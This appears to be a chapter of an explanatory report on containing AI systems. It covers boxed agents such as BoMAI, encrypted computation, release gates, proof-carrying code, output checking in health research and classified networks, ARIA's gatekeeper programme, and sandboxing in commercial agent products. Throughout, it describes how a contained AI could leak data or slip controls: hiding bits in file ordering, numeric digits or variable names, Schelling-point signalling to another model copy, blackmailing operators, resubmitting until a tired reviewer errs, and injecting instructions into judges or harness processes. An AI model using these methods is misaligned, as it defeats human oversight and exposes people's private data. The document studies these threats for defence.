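In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) allow much freer answers but limit which rewards the system tries to obtain. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learner, so it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. A sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would ordinarily get the most reward by taking control of it and stopping anyone from taking it back.

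BoMAI runs on a computer with no outside connection, in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues designed the room to block every known way for information to get in or out. BoMAI works in episodes with a time limit. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward.

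Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to copy it onto the internet. The operator can do this only after leaving the room, when the episode is over and its rewards are final. The copy might give BoMAI great power, but it can't increase the reward that BoMAI was trying to maximise. If the episode continued after the door opened, BoMAI would have a reason to influence what the operator did outside, because that could raise the remaining rewards.

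This argument assumes that BoMAI understands its situation correctly, which it has to learn from experience. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, that experience can't show whether the reward is the number the operator typed or the number stored in a certain memory cell. Under the second hypothesis, someone could still change the reward after the episode by tampering with the cell, so BoMAI would have a reason to make that happen.

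Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. A world-model (BoMAI's description of how its surroundings respond) that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

If β is ½, every additional 20 cells of memory reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a million. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the episode ends has to track only the room. A model in which outside events affect the reward also has to compute those events before it can produce the reward, so it should need more memory.

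They call a world-model *benign* if the rewards of an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. Their main safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's most probable world-model is always benign) = 1.

If the designers want this probability to be at least 99%, for example, a strong enough memory penalty will achieve it. In the proof, BoMAI's leading model becomes as accurate as required, given enough experience. With a strong enough penalty, the leading model also probably ends up needing no more memory than the true model. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one, so it can't remain in the lead.

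The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true environment is among the world-models that BoMAI considers. This requires such an enormous collection of models that no real computer could run the algorithm.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.
- Nobody tampers with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

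The evidence for the assumption about memory is slight. Cohen and colleagues found that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks. They present this as a proof of concept, and it falls far short of showing that the assumption holds for every accurate model of a room and the world around it.

The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI will be safe. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that the rewards stop when the door opens well before it has learned enough about the outside world to make plans there. This seems plausible for a learner that starts with no knowledge, but a language model trained on human writing would start its first episode with a great deal of knowledge about the outside world.

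Other theorems show that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, provided that the true environment and the mentor's way of acting are both among the possibilities it considers. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, less and less often as BoMAI has less to learn. But a high reward means that the operator found an answer convincing, and a convincing answer can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a team could use later episodes to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal, and become better judges by doing so.

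They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. But an operator who does nothing also gets no benefit from the session. In normal use, the operator leaves the room with everything BoMAI has written and acts on some of it. The walls protect the outside world until the door opens, and after that its safety depends on BoMAI's indifference to what happens there.

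### What the system may learn about the outside

Chalmers argued that a leakproof world must also stop information from getting in. A system that had read human texts could work out how its observers think, then choose its behaviour accordingly. Even without such texts, oddities in the design of the virtual world could reveal that somebody had made it. He therefore recommended avoiding communication with the systems and giving them as little information about people as possible.

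Current language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so this restriction is no longer possible for them in its strict form. Even the strict form would not conceal everything from a very capable learner. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that the outside world exists without ever observing it. Restricting the input also makes a system less useful. BoMAI, for example, could propose cancer treatments only if the operator gave it relevant data.

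Operators can still withhold particular facts, as placeholders do with credentials, by leaving out names or removing records that the question doesn't require. But they shouldn't rely on hiding the rules of the box. Yampolskiy meant his protocol to prevent leaks even if the AI had a full description of it. It is safer to assume that the AI knows the rules, particularly when they may be in its training data.

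### Computing under encryption

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed a box made of encryption. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simpler method, the textbook form of the RSA cipher, shows how this is possible. To encrypt a number *a*, it raises *a* to a fixed power *e* and keeps the remainder after division by a large number *n*. Anyone can then multiply two encrypted numbers:

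*a*^*e* × *b*^*e* = (*ab*)^*e* (keeping remainders after division by *n*).

Multiplying the RSA-encrypted forms of *a* and *b* gives the encrypted form of *ab*, and the person who does the multiplication doesn't need to know *a*, *b* or their product. RSA allows only multiplication of encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic methods also allow addition, and the two operations together are enough for any computation of fixed length.

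In Christiano's box, a key-holder encrypts the AI program and its input and gives them to another machine, which runs the program for a set number of steps. That machine performs the same operations whatever the encrypted data contains, so its timing and power use should reveal nothing about the AI's work. This addresses the covert channels that the sandboxes and virtual machines described earlier leave open. Someone who stole the machine would get only encrypted data. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy class Christiano's work as a heavy form of containment. Encrypted computation is far slower than ordinary computation, and an encrypted program can't use a browser or a shell while it runs, because those tools would need to read its requests.

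Only the key-holder can read the result, so the key has to stay away from the machine that runs the program. A decrypted answer can mislead the key-holder like any other answer. The key-holder could decrypt only 10 bits and destroy the rest to get a low-bandwidth oracle with much stronger containment.

### One bit on the most damaging fact

Whether 10 bits are few enough depends on what they convey. Schroeder de Witt argues that a bound on information doesn't by itself give a bound on harm. He returns to Lampson's customer, whose bill can leak her data to the service's owner. If she can tell whether the bill is roughly plausible but can't calculate it herself, her only guarantee is that the total leak can't exceed the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of bills.

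If the service is an ordinary program with a flaw, a small leak will probably do little damage, because there is no reason for it to contain the worst fact in her record. Schroeder de Witt considers a service and an owner that can both reason strategically. Because they know similar things about the world, they may independently settle on the same fact as the one worth sending. Game theorists call such an obvious common choice a Schelling point. For example, two friends who have lost each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station without having arranged it. The service then only has to send the fact's value, without identifying the fact. One bit is enough to report whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

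Suppose an isolated AI has a patient's medical record and may output only one of 1,024 appointment times, which can carry at most 10 bits of information. The patient's insurer can see the appointment and uses an agent built on the same model. If both systems treat an odd-numbered slot as the sign of a serious diagnosis, one bit tells the insurer's agent whether the patient has one. The AI can still choose a convenient time from 512 slots, so the appointment looks normal. An auditor could correctly certify that the AI had released no more than 10 bits from a record of several million bits, even though it had leaked the seriousness of the diagnosis.

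The older theory already allows for this kind of compression, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that its bounds on information remain true. He is concerned that a strategic sender can choose what the compression preserves according to the damage that information will do. He acknowledges that researchers on information flow have long measured leaks by their value to an attacker, but in their models the analyst specifies in advance what the attacker values. Strategic agents may settle on a fact that the analyst hadn't considered.

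He also does not expect better monitoring to solve the problem as models improve. More capable monitors are better at finding channels and reducing their capacity, but senders also improve at choosing what to send through the capacity that remains. One standard test, in which an auditor poses as the sender's accomplice, stops working if the agents can verify each other's identity.

This argument is conceptual, and the evidence supports only some of its steps. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games. He also cites preliminary evidence, partly from a forthcoming paper, that agents with tools may be able to build covert channels from published descriptions. He does not cite an experiment in which a confined model picked out the most damaging fact in a record and sent it to a recipient who understood it.

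The inference from a small leak to a small harm still holds, he writes, if a designer can establish at least one of three conditions:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The communicating parties don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to convey a fact. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability *p*, it is

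H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A yes-or-no fact with even odds carries 1 bit of information. A diagnosis that applies to 1% of patients carries only about 0.08 bits per patient, so a channel would have to be extremely narrow to carry less than that. Capacity limits still protect model weights because the weights are so large.

### The fixed list under the three conditions

The low-bandwidth oracle fails the condition about the sender because Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume an arbitrarily intelligent sender. An operator with a weaker model might try to show that the model can't plan such a signal, but that finding would cover only one model's abilities, and the operator would have to repeat the work for the next model.

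The oracle also fails the capacity condition. A list of 1,024 answers can carry ten bits, while an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact requires only one, which even a list of two answers can carry. A capacity slightly below the fact's entropy wouldn't be very reassuring either, since the recipient can still learn from a partial signal that a diagnosis has become much more likely. Elsewhere in his note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter standard, that the channel should carry almost no information about the harmful fact. He says that meeting this standard against a strategic sender means removing the channel, because the sender will use any remaining capacity to convey that fact.

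The condition about shared knowledge is more promising, because a signal needs a recipient who understands it. If only the operators see the answer, and they already have the record, they learn nothing new from a coded diagnosis. But most useful answers have effects that others can observe, such as a purchase or an appointment. If another copy of the same model can observe them, the two copies share as much knowledge as any two parties could. Armstrong and O'Rourke's pair of 5-bit oracles would also share this much knowledge if the operators made them from one model.

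Operators can further limit the harm by controlling what information the oracle receives. If it never receives the medical record, the most harmful fact available to it may be fairly harmless. Operators can also decide which answers to allow based on their consequences instead of their length. Schroeder de Witt's objection defeats a rule that permits any message under a certain number of bits, because that rule relies on the inference he rejects. The objection is weaker against the scientist's choice between two cures, because the expert panel can examine what would follow from each answer. But the panel's inspection covers only the harm from *acting* on the answer, and someone outside could still read the choice as a signal.

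The developer's agent could meet both requirements if it never saw a secret and could report only one of ten fixed verdicts on the settings file. Each verdict would also have to lead to a step that the colleague might have taken anyway. But the developer also asked for a corrected file, which could take far more than ten forms, so somebody has to check its contents before it leaves the sandbox.

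## Releasing only outputs that pass an independent check

The developer can't list every acceptable version of the settings file, but she can describe what an acceptable version must look like and have a program outside the sandbox check each file against that description. Such a program is a release gate. Output-governed release means that nothing leaves a contained system without passing through a release gate. The phrase isn't an established term, but operating-system designers, statisticians and intelligence agencies have all built systems that roughly fit it.

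### The path of one output

For the settings file, the arrangement would work like this:

1. **The agent works in isolation.** The only connection out of its sandbox leads to the gate.
2. **The agent submits an output in a fixed format.** Here, the output is a list of setting names and values, perhaps with evidence that they are acceptable.
3. **The gate checks the submission.** It runs on another machine, under rules the agent can't change. It handles the submission purely as data and never executes it.
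4. **The gate approves or refuses.** An approved file goes out exactly as the gate checked it. A refused file stays in quarantine until a person has looked at it.
5. **The gate records the decision**, along with the rule it applied and a digital fingerprint of the file.

Only the finished file has to pass the check, so the agent can work more freely than it could if it were limited to typed actions. It can use a shell, install packages and try several versions of the file, as long as the sandbox contains it.

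The gate should release its own copy of the file, or the agent could change the contents after the check. Ideally, the gate would write a new file from the names and values it accepted, because the agent could hide data in the order of the original's settings. If the file has 20 settings that may appear in any order, the agent can arrange them in 20! ways. The order alone can therefore carry log₂(20!), or about 61 bits, which is enough for seven characters of a password. Sorting the settings and dropping the comments prevents the agent from hiding data in either, but it could still use the values.

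Refusals give the agent information about the gate. An agent that learns exactly why the gate refused a file can design its next attempt to exploit gaps in the gate's checks. But an honest agent needs the same explanation to correct its mistakes. One compromise is to explain refusals but limit the number of attempts.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 could divide it by each prime in turn, and would succeed at the twenty-fourth, 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The checker doesn't need to trust whoever found the numbers or know how they did it.

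Mathematical proofs also seem much easier to check than to find, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) builds on this widespread belief. The producer can spend hours searching by any method, while the gate needs only a simple program that checks the finished proof line by line and doesn't have to become more sophisticated when the producer becomes more capable.

This advantage depends on a question with a definite answer and evidence that a checker can follow. A gate can easily check that every value in the settings file is within its permitted range, but checking that these are the best settings for the developer's server could take as much work as choosing them did.

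### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried this approach on packet filters. These are small programs that an application installs in the operating system's kernel to pick out the network packets it wants. A faulty filter could damage the whole machine, so the kernel accepted only filters that obeyed four rules:

- A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory.
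- It may write only to the scratch area.
- All its jumps must go forward, so it always finishes.
- It must leave certain processor registers unchanged.

The outsider who writes the filter also writes a proof that it obeys the rules, and sends both to the kernel. The kernel works backwards through the filter's instructions to derive a statement that must be true if the filter is safe. Then it checks whether the proof establishes that statement.

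A simpler example of theirs shows what such a statement looks like. A table in the kernel holds a tag and a number, and a program may change the number only if the tag isn't zero. The program adds one to the number, skips to the end if the tag is zero, and otherwise writes the result back to address *a*. Part of the statement the kernel derives is

tag ≠ 0 ⇒ *a* is writable.

The rules guarantee this, so the proof is short. If the program didn't skip to the end when the tag was zero, the statement would simply be "*a* is writable". That doesn't follow from the rules, so the program couldn't have a valid proof.

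The kernel derives the statement to be proved, so an outsider gains nothing by proving a different one. Changing the program after writing the proof will usually change the statement too, so the proof no longer fits. If someone changes both the program and the proof, and the proof still passes, the new program is also safe. The kernel can therefore accept a filter without checking who wrote it. Necula contrasts this with digital signatures, which depend on people who may make mistakes or act maliciously.

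Necula and Lee wrote four filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Their prototype took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no help, and checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C code, short enough for a sceptical programmer to rewrite from scratch. The filters ran about ten times as fast as ordinary filters, which the kernel checks while they run.

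Finding the proofs was the weak point. The prototype sometimes couldn't finish a proof until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic, and Necula and Lee warn that the task is "not completely automatable" in general. For larger programs, Necula thought it more promising to have the compiler generate the proof as it translates the code.

### Results from a secure research environment

Health researchers work under a similar arrangement, except that the checkers are people. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patient records in England, keeps the records and the detailed results on secure servers. Its guide *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* limits requests to files the project needs, in permitted formats and sizes, and requires researchers to explain each request. Under the platform's *Permitted Outputs Policy*, two trained checkers review the files independently,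 and OpenSAFELY releases them only if the checkers confirm that the results don't disclose anything about individuals.

The main rule is to remove small counts. If a table shows one person aged 21–30 with heart disease, a neighbour may be able to identify them. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* requires researchers to remove every count of 7 or fewer and asks them to round the rest to the nearest 5. The threshold is partly a matter of convention. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service for health data allows no count below 10 except for missing data (HBS, 2026).

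OpenSAFELY used to remove only counts of 5 or fewer, then round the rest to the nearest 5, so a printed 5 revealed that the true count was 6 or 7. Under the current rule, the lowest printed count is 10, which can stand for any true count from 8 to 12.

Tables that are harmless separately can also reveal private information when combined. In one of OpenSAFELY's examples, one table counts 20 people aged 21–30 and another counts 19 men in the same age group, so anyone can subtract and find that the group includes exactly one woman. Rounding makes both numbers 20, which hides this. A gate that checks each output by itself would miss such combinations, so it needs either a record of earlier releases or a rule, such as rounding, that protects against most of them.

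OpenSAFELY's checkers withhold some kinds of result unless the researcher can show that the results don't reveal anyone's data. *'Safe Outputs' and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023), from the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group behind the platform, calls these "unsafe statistics".

These rules suit honest researchers who might disclose something by accident, but they may not stop an untrusted agent from leaking data deliberately. OpenSAFELY considers the coefficients of a statistical model generally safe "as long as these are genuine analyses", but a coefficient with 15 digits can carry almost 50 bits, and an agent could encode part of a patient's record in the last few digits. A check on an AI system's results would have to rerun the analysis itself or cut the numbers to very few digits.

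### Guards and one-way links between classified networks

When governments move data out of classified networks, they use guards, which are systems that check data passing between networks of different secrecy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) requires agencies to have a "trustworthy source" review, authorise and digitally sign all data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. The source may be a person or a system, but the chief information security officer must first verify and authorise it.

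When someone exports the data by hand, for example on a removable disk, a further check validates the signature and searches all text for keywords. Data that fails goes into quarantine. Staff must log every transfer and, for these systems, verify the logs in full at least once a month. The signature ties the approval to the exact data the source reviewed, so nobody can swap in another file afterwards. The keyword search is much weaker, since an agent could express a secret in other words.

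The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) also has rules to keep the checker independent. Administrators must manage the checker over a secure path isolated from all the networks it connects. No administrator should have enough privileges to abuse it alone. Data entering a more secret network and data leaving it must take isolated paths, each with its own security functions.

The directorate requires one-way links to use an evaluated diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. An intruder who breaks in through a diode can't carry data out the same way. A diode used to release an agent's outputs would point outwards, so nobody outside could send the agent instructions through it. But the diode restricts only the direction of the data, so a stolen password could go out through it as easily as a settings file.

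Guards work best on predictable data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) lists the transfer of fixed-format messages between government and military systems among their typical uses. It also lists ordinary business documents, which leave far more room for hidden content. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions against treating the technology as a single appliance that eliminates the risk between two networks.

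### Guaranteed Safe AI

A packet filter is a favourable case because engineers know exactly what each processor instruction does. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose similar guarantees for AI systems whose effects reach much further. Their approach has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave and respond to it.
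- **A safety specification** states the property that the system has to satisfy.
- **A verifier** provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, according to the world model.

The guarantee might be a limit on the added risk of using an output compared with doing nothing:

P(harm if the output is used) − P(harm if nothing is done) ≤ ε,

for every world model under consideration. Suppose an AI system proposes tomorrow's schedule for a country's power stations, the harm is a blackout, and ε is one in a million. The gate would release the schedule only if the verifier could establish that limit.

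The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where the designers are unsure, it should if possible allow for more than will really happen. If they expect demand of 30 to 40 gigawatts, they might model anything from 25 to 45. This makes the limit harder to establish, but the result still holds if demand is somewhat outside the expected range. If they leave out storms that bring down several power lines at once, such a storm could cause a blackout even if the proof is correct.

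### What became of ARIA's gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to turn this approach into a working system through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs and show how to build a "gatekeeper" that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). One group of researchers would develop a language for world models and a way to check proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning (ARIA, 2025). Other teams would test the gatekeeper on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

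By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and verification, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis by the programme's new director, Ammann. AI had progressed faster than the programme expected, so ARIA saw more value in building better tools for general AI systems than in training a specialised one. The programme had also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

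ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, gives another reason. The applications were meant to show that releasing AI through a gatekeeper would be much less risky than letting people talk to a general-purpose model directly. ARIA made that plan on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which it considers false. It dropped the second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, with a funding call that closed on 1 July. The call covered both verifying critical software and trying to break it.

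The programme has published only modest results so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it. ARIA is still developing the tools, and neither Ammann nor the programme's main page describes a working gatekeeper. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The change of plan is evidence that it is hard to get gatekeepers adopted, but it is little evidence about whether one could work. Much of the technical idea survives in the new design, in which AI agents would do the difficult search for proofs and a small trusted program would check them. In earlier projects such as seL4, the work of proving grew too fast with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can remove that obstacle.

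### A program that may write to only one folder

Suppose the developer wants a program that reads the server's log files every night and writes a summary of each to a folder, *F*. She asks the agent to write it, and the gate will release it only with a machine-checked proof that it writes nowhere else. The safety policy is:

For every input, and every write the program makes on that input, the destination is inside *F*.

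Someone other than the agent writes this policy. The agent must write its program in a small language whose only effects are reading log files and writing files, so the program can't open network connections or start other programs.

In the agent's first version, the program takes a name from the first line of each log and writes the summary to *F*/name. The gate derives the statement that needs proof:

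For every possible name, *F*/name is inside *F*.

This is false. The name "../settings" refers to a file one level above the folder, and a faulty or malicious log might contain it. The agent can't supply a valid proof, so the gate refuses the program. In its second version, the agent adds a line that skips any log whose name isn't made up entirely of letters, digits and hyphens. The gate derives a new statement:

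If a name contains only letters, digits and hyphens, *F*/name is inside *F*.

This follows from the rules for file paths, and the agent supplies a proof. The gate checks the proof, signs the program and releases it. Necula and Lee point out that when a proof is difficult, the programmer can insert an extra check that slows the program slightly but makes its safety easier to prove.

The proof covers every log file the program could be given. It relies on the policy, the checker and the description of how the language and the file system behave. That description must account for links, because a link inside *F* can lead outside it, as in PocketFlow's workspace.

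Much remains open even if all of that is correct:

- **The summaries may be wrong.** The policy restricts where the program writes but not what it writes.
- **The program may put secrets in the folder.** If a log contains a password and colleagues can read *F*, they can read the password.
- **Other software may act on the files.** If another program loads its settings from *F*, writing to *F* can change what that program does.
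- **The software underneath may be faulty.** Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lay undiscovered for nearly a decade and gave programs more rights than they should have. They recommend running verified software inside a sandbox anyway.
- **The program is itself an output.** The agent can hide a password in the names of its variables, and the proof will still be valid. The gate could replace the names with numbers and keep the proof to itself, but the agent would still have many ways to write the same program.

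A file permission could enforce the folder rule while the program runs, and would be much simpler than a proof if that were the only rule. Proofs are worth the effort when file permissions can't express a rule, or when stopping a program halfway would do damage.

### Does undecidability rule out a gate?

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

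Suppose someone did have a procedure that always recognised harmful programs. Take any program *T* with an input *I*, and build a new program *D* that does two things:

1. It simulates *T* on *I*, without letting the simulation affect anything outside.
2. If the simulation stops, it does something harmful.

*D* is harmful exactly when *T* stops on *I*, so the procedure could solve the halting problem by examining *D*. Turing showed that no procedure can solve the halting problem, so this one can't exist.

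The proof is sound, but a release gate doesn't need such a procedure. It only has to check whether the proof submitted with an output is valid. A proof has a finite number of lines, so checking it always ends. If someone submits *D* without a proof that *T* runs forever, the gate doesn't have to work out whether *T* does. It refuses *D*, even though *D* may be harmless.

The drawback of this reply is that the gate will refuse harmless programs. A gate that refuses everything meets the safety requirement, and the theorem implies that any gate that never approves a harmful program must refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly refused only a thousand, its owners could add those to a list of exceptions and would then have a procedure that was right about every program. No such procedure can exist, and the same argument rules out any other finite number of wrongful refusals.

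A checker that refuses infinitely many programs may still refuse few that anyone wants. Its designers can accept only programs in a form that is easier to check. The packet filters, for example, could only jump forward, so they all stopped and the halting problem didn't arise. This restriction excludes many useful programs, but programmers can often rewrite them to fit.

The check will sometimes block valuable results. In OpenSAFELY's tables, a finding that nobody or everybody in a group has some condition can reveal something about each member. Researchers may have to remove it, though OpenSAFELY acknowledges that such findings are often the most useful for policy. It allows exceptions only if a result is important to the study's conclusions and the risk is very low. Without such a firm limit, people will constantly press for exceptions to a check that blocks too much.

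Defining harm is a harder problem than undecidability. The theorem assumes a definition of harm, but nobody has one that a checker could apply to every program.

### What the specification leaves out

Ammann expects that as automated tools take over finding and checking proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. A mistake in either doesn't show up as a failed proof. The policy about folder *F* is a small example, since it doesn't cover passwords. A power schedule that meets a limit on blackouts might still cut off one hospital every night if the specification counts only national failures.

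Ordinary engineers also write incomplete specifications, but the products they check usually aren't designed to exploit the gaps. A producer with harmful aims would look for an output that satisfied every written rule and did damage in some way the rules didn't mention. Even a strong proof wouldn't help, because the output would satisfy the specification.

ARIA wants tools that present people with edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, which could help them find some of the gaps before release. It also wants monitors that compare the world model with the real world after release and raise an alarm if the two diverge. By then the output is already in use, so an alarm helps only with decisions that someone can still reverse.

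People may also disagree about what the specification should contain. For example, the acceptable risk of a blackout depends on what people would pay to avoid one and on who would lose power first. Ammann treats this as a question for social science, and ARIA has funded work on how to gather and combine the preferences of the people affected.

### Free text and its readers

A proof can restrict where a report goes and which files the agent used to write it, but it can't establish that the report won't mislead its reader. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and deception from what their method can guarantee. No formula separates a fair summary from a slanted one, so a gate can only refuse the summary or release it without checking whether it is fair.

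Another language model could judge the text and might catch many bad reports. But that model, like Guillotine's misbehaviour detector, would be too large to verify, and a report can contain instructions aimed at it.

A better approach is to turn as much of the report as possible into claims that the gate can test. The developer's colleague mainly needs to know which setting changed, its old and new values, and whether the server's tests still pass. The gate can compare the two versions of the file, run the tests in a fresh sandbox and write those lines of the report without using the agent's wording. These checks don't cover the agent's explanation of why the change was necessary, which the gate could withhold or deliver separately with a warning that nobody has checked it.

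Even then, the agent would have some influence over the colleague. It chooses which setting to change, and so decides what the colleague will think about. A colleague who sees that a gate has approved the report may also read the unchecked part less critically.

### Reviewers who can't keep up

People have to check the outputs that a program can't, which slows release. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports review times for 75 requests. About 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30. Those times are easily manageable for a researcher, but may not be for an organisation with many agents. At 10 minutes per review, with two reviewers for each output, 1,000 outputs a day would take about 333 hours, or 48 people working seven hours each. Researchers also have to wait for a reviewer to become free. In Northern Ireland, HBS allows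 up to 20 working days to clear final results.

Code is especially hard for people to review. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need 40 hours to read it once, and could still miss a deliberately hidden flaw.

Tired reviewers make mistakes, and a persistent agent can take advantage of them. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of harmful outputs, and the agent keeps submitting new versions. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

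1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A gate should therefore stop the agent after a few refusals instead of judging each attempt on its own. Approval prompts in agent products have the same problem when users have to answer too many of them.

Organisations can reduce the demands on reviewers by having them examine rules instead of individual outputs. If reviewers took a week to examine the policy for folder *F* carefully, every later program that needs the same policy could use it, and the machine could check each proof. Reviewers would then have time for the outputs that no program can judge. If there are still too many of those, the organisation has to let the queue grow to keep the system contained, since the alternative is to release work that nobody has properly read.

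## How agent products are contained in practice

Companies that sell agents mostly avoid such a queue by checking very little of what the agent produces. They draw a boundary around the agent, let it work freely inside, and stop it only when it tries to cross. Their products differ in how strong the boundary is, who may open it, and what can cross it without anyone checking.

### Three boundaries from one company

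Anthropic has shipped three agents, each with a different boundary. It says it chose each boundary based partly on how well the typical user could judge what the agent was about to do.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the agent runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. No code runs on the user's computer. If the developer uploaded her settings file, the agent could correct the copy, but she would have to put it back in the repository herself. Anthropic faces the conventional security problem of protecting its own servers and keeping customers out of one another's sessions. Most of the work before launch therefore went into network settings, authentication between internal services, and the software that manages the containers.

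Claude Code runs on the developer's machine and can use its files, shell and network. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic thought its users could handle this because most are programmers, who can read a shell command and already install packages from strangers several times a week. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the approval prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox, built on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write in the project folder without asking, but has no network access by default. Anthropic published the sandbox's code so that outsiders can inspect it.

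Claude Cowork is for general office work, and many of its users couldn't tell whether a shell command deletes temporary files or everything. Its containment therefore can't depend on asking them. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user chooses and the agent's own settings folder. The user can make the shared folder read-only, allow reading and writing, or allow reading and writing but not deleting. Company administrators can also restrict which folders their staff may share.

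### What Anthropic moved out of the virtual machine

In the first version of Cowork, the harness loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the code. Anthropic saw a security advantage in this because no outside process had the authority to exempt a command from containment. Claude Code has a process outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can get that process to make an exception.

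The engineers gave up this arrangement to improve reliability. Because the loop now runs on the host, the agent can still answer the user and help diagnose the problem when the virtual machine fails to start.

Anthropic moved the local tool servers, which connect the agent to other software on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. The servers were harder to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine broke software they depended on. Some couldn't run inside it at all because they had to work with programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to permit.

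Moving the loop out of the virtual machine probably weakened containment only slightly, as long as the loop can't run the agent's commands on the host. The move may even improve security, since Microsoft separated the harness of its SRE agent from the agent's code to stop the agent from tampering with the harness. Moving the tool servers out weakened containment more, because the virtual machine no longer limits them.

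An administrator can at least read a local server's code and keep it at one version, but the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does at any time after the customer approves it. Anthropic continuously reviews the remote tools in its own directory and advises customers to try any others on fake data first.

### OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run on the developer's machine or in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs locally, the operating system enforces a sandbox that typically limits the agent to the current project, and network access is off. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for permission. The user answers these requests by default but can hand eligible ones to a reviewer agent. The user can also turn off the sandbox with the "danger-full-access" setting and turn off approval requests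 with a second setting.

A user can turn on network access with one line in a settings file, but restricting it to chosen destinations requires a separate feature. A user who changes only that line may give the agent's commands much wider access than she intended.

The cloud version works in two phases. Setup scripts first run with full internet access, so they can install whatever the project needs. The agent then takes over, with internet access off unless the user has enabled it. A malicious package could still use the network during setup. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* tells users to permit only the domains and methods they need, and always to review the agent's outputs and work log, which makes the user the release gate described in the previous section.

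OpenAI's own staff use Codex under tighter rules. *Running Codex safely* describes a centrally managed network policy that permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The company's configuration also prevents employees from choosing full-access mode.

### OpenClaw, with and without a wrapper

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, first released in November 2025, that runs on a user's own machine and can work with their files, shell, email, calendar and messaging accounts. It can extend its abilities by installing "skills", which are instructions and sometimes programs written by third parties. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-hosting site GitHub and had more than 100 entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, five of them critical.

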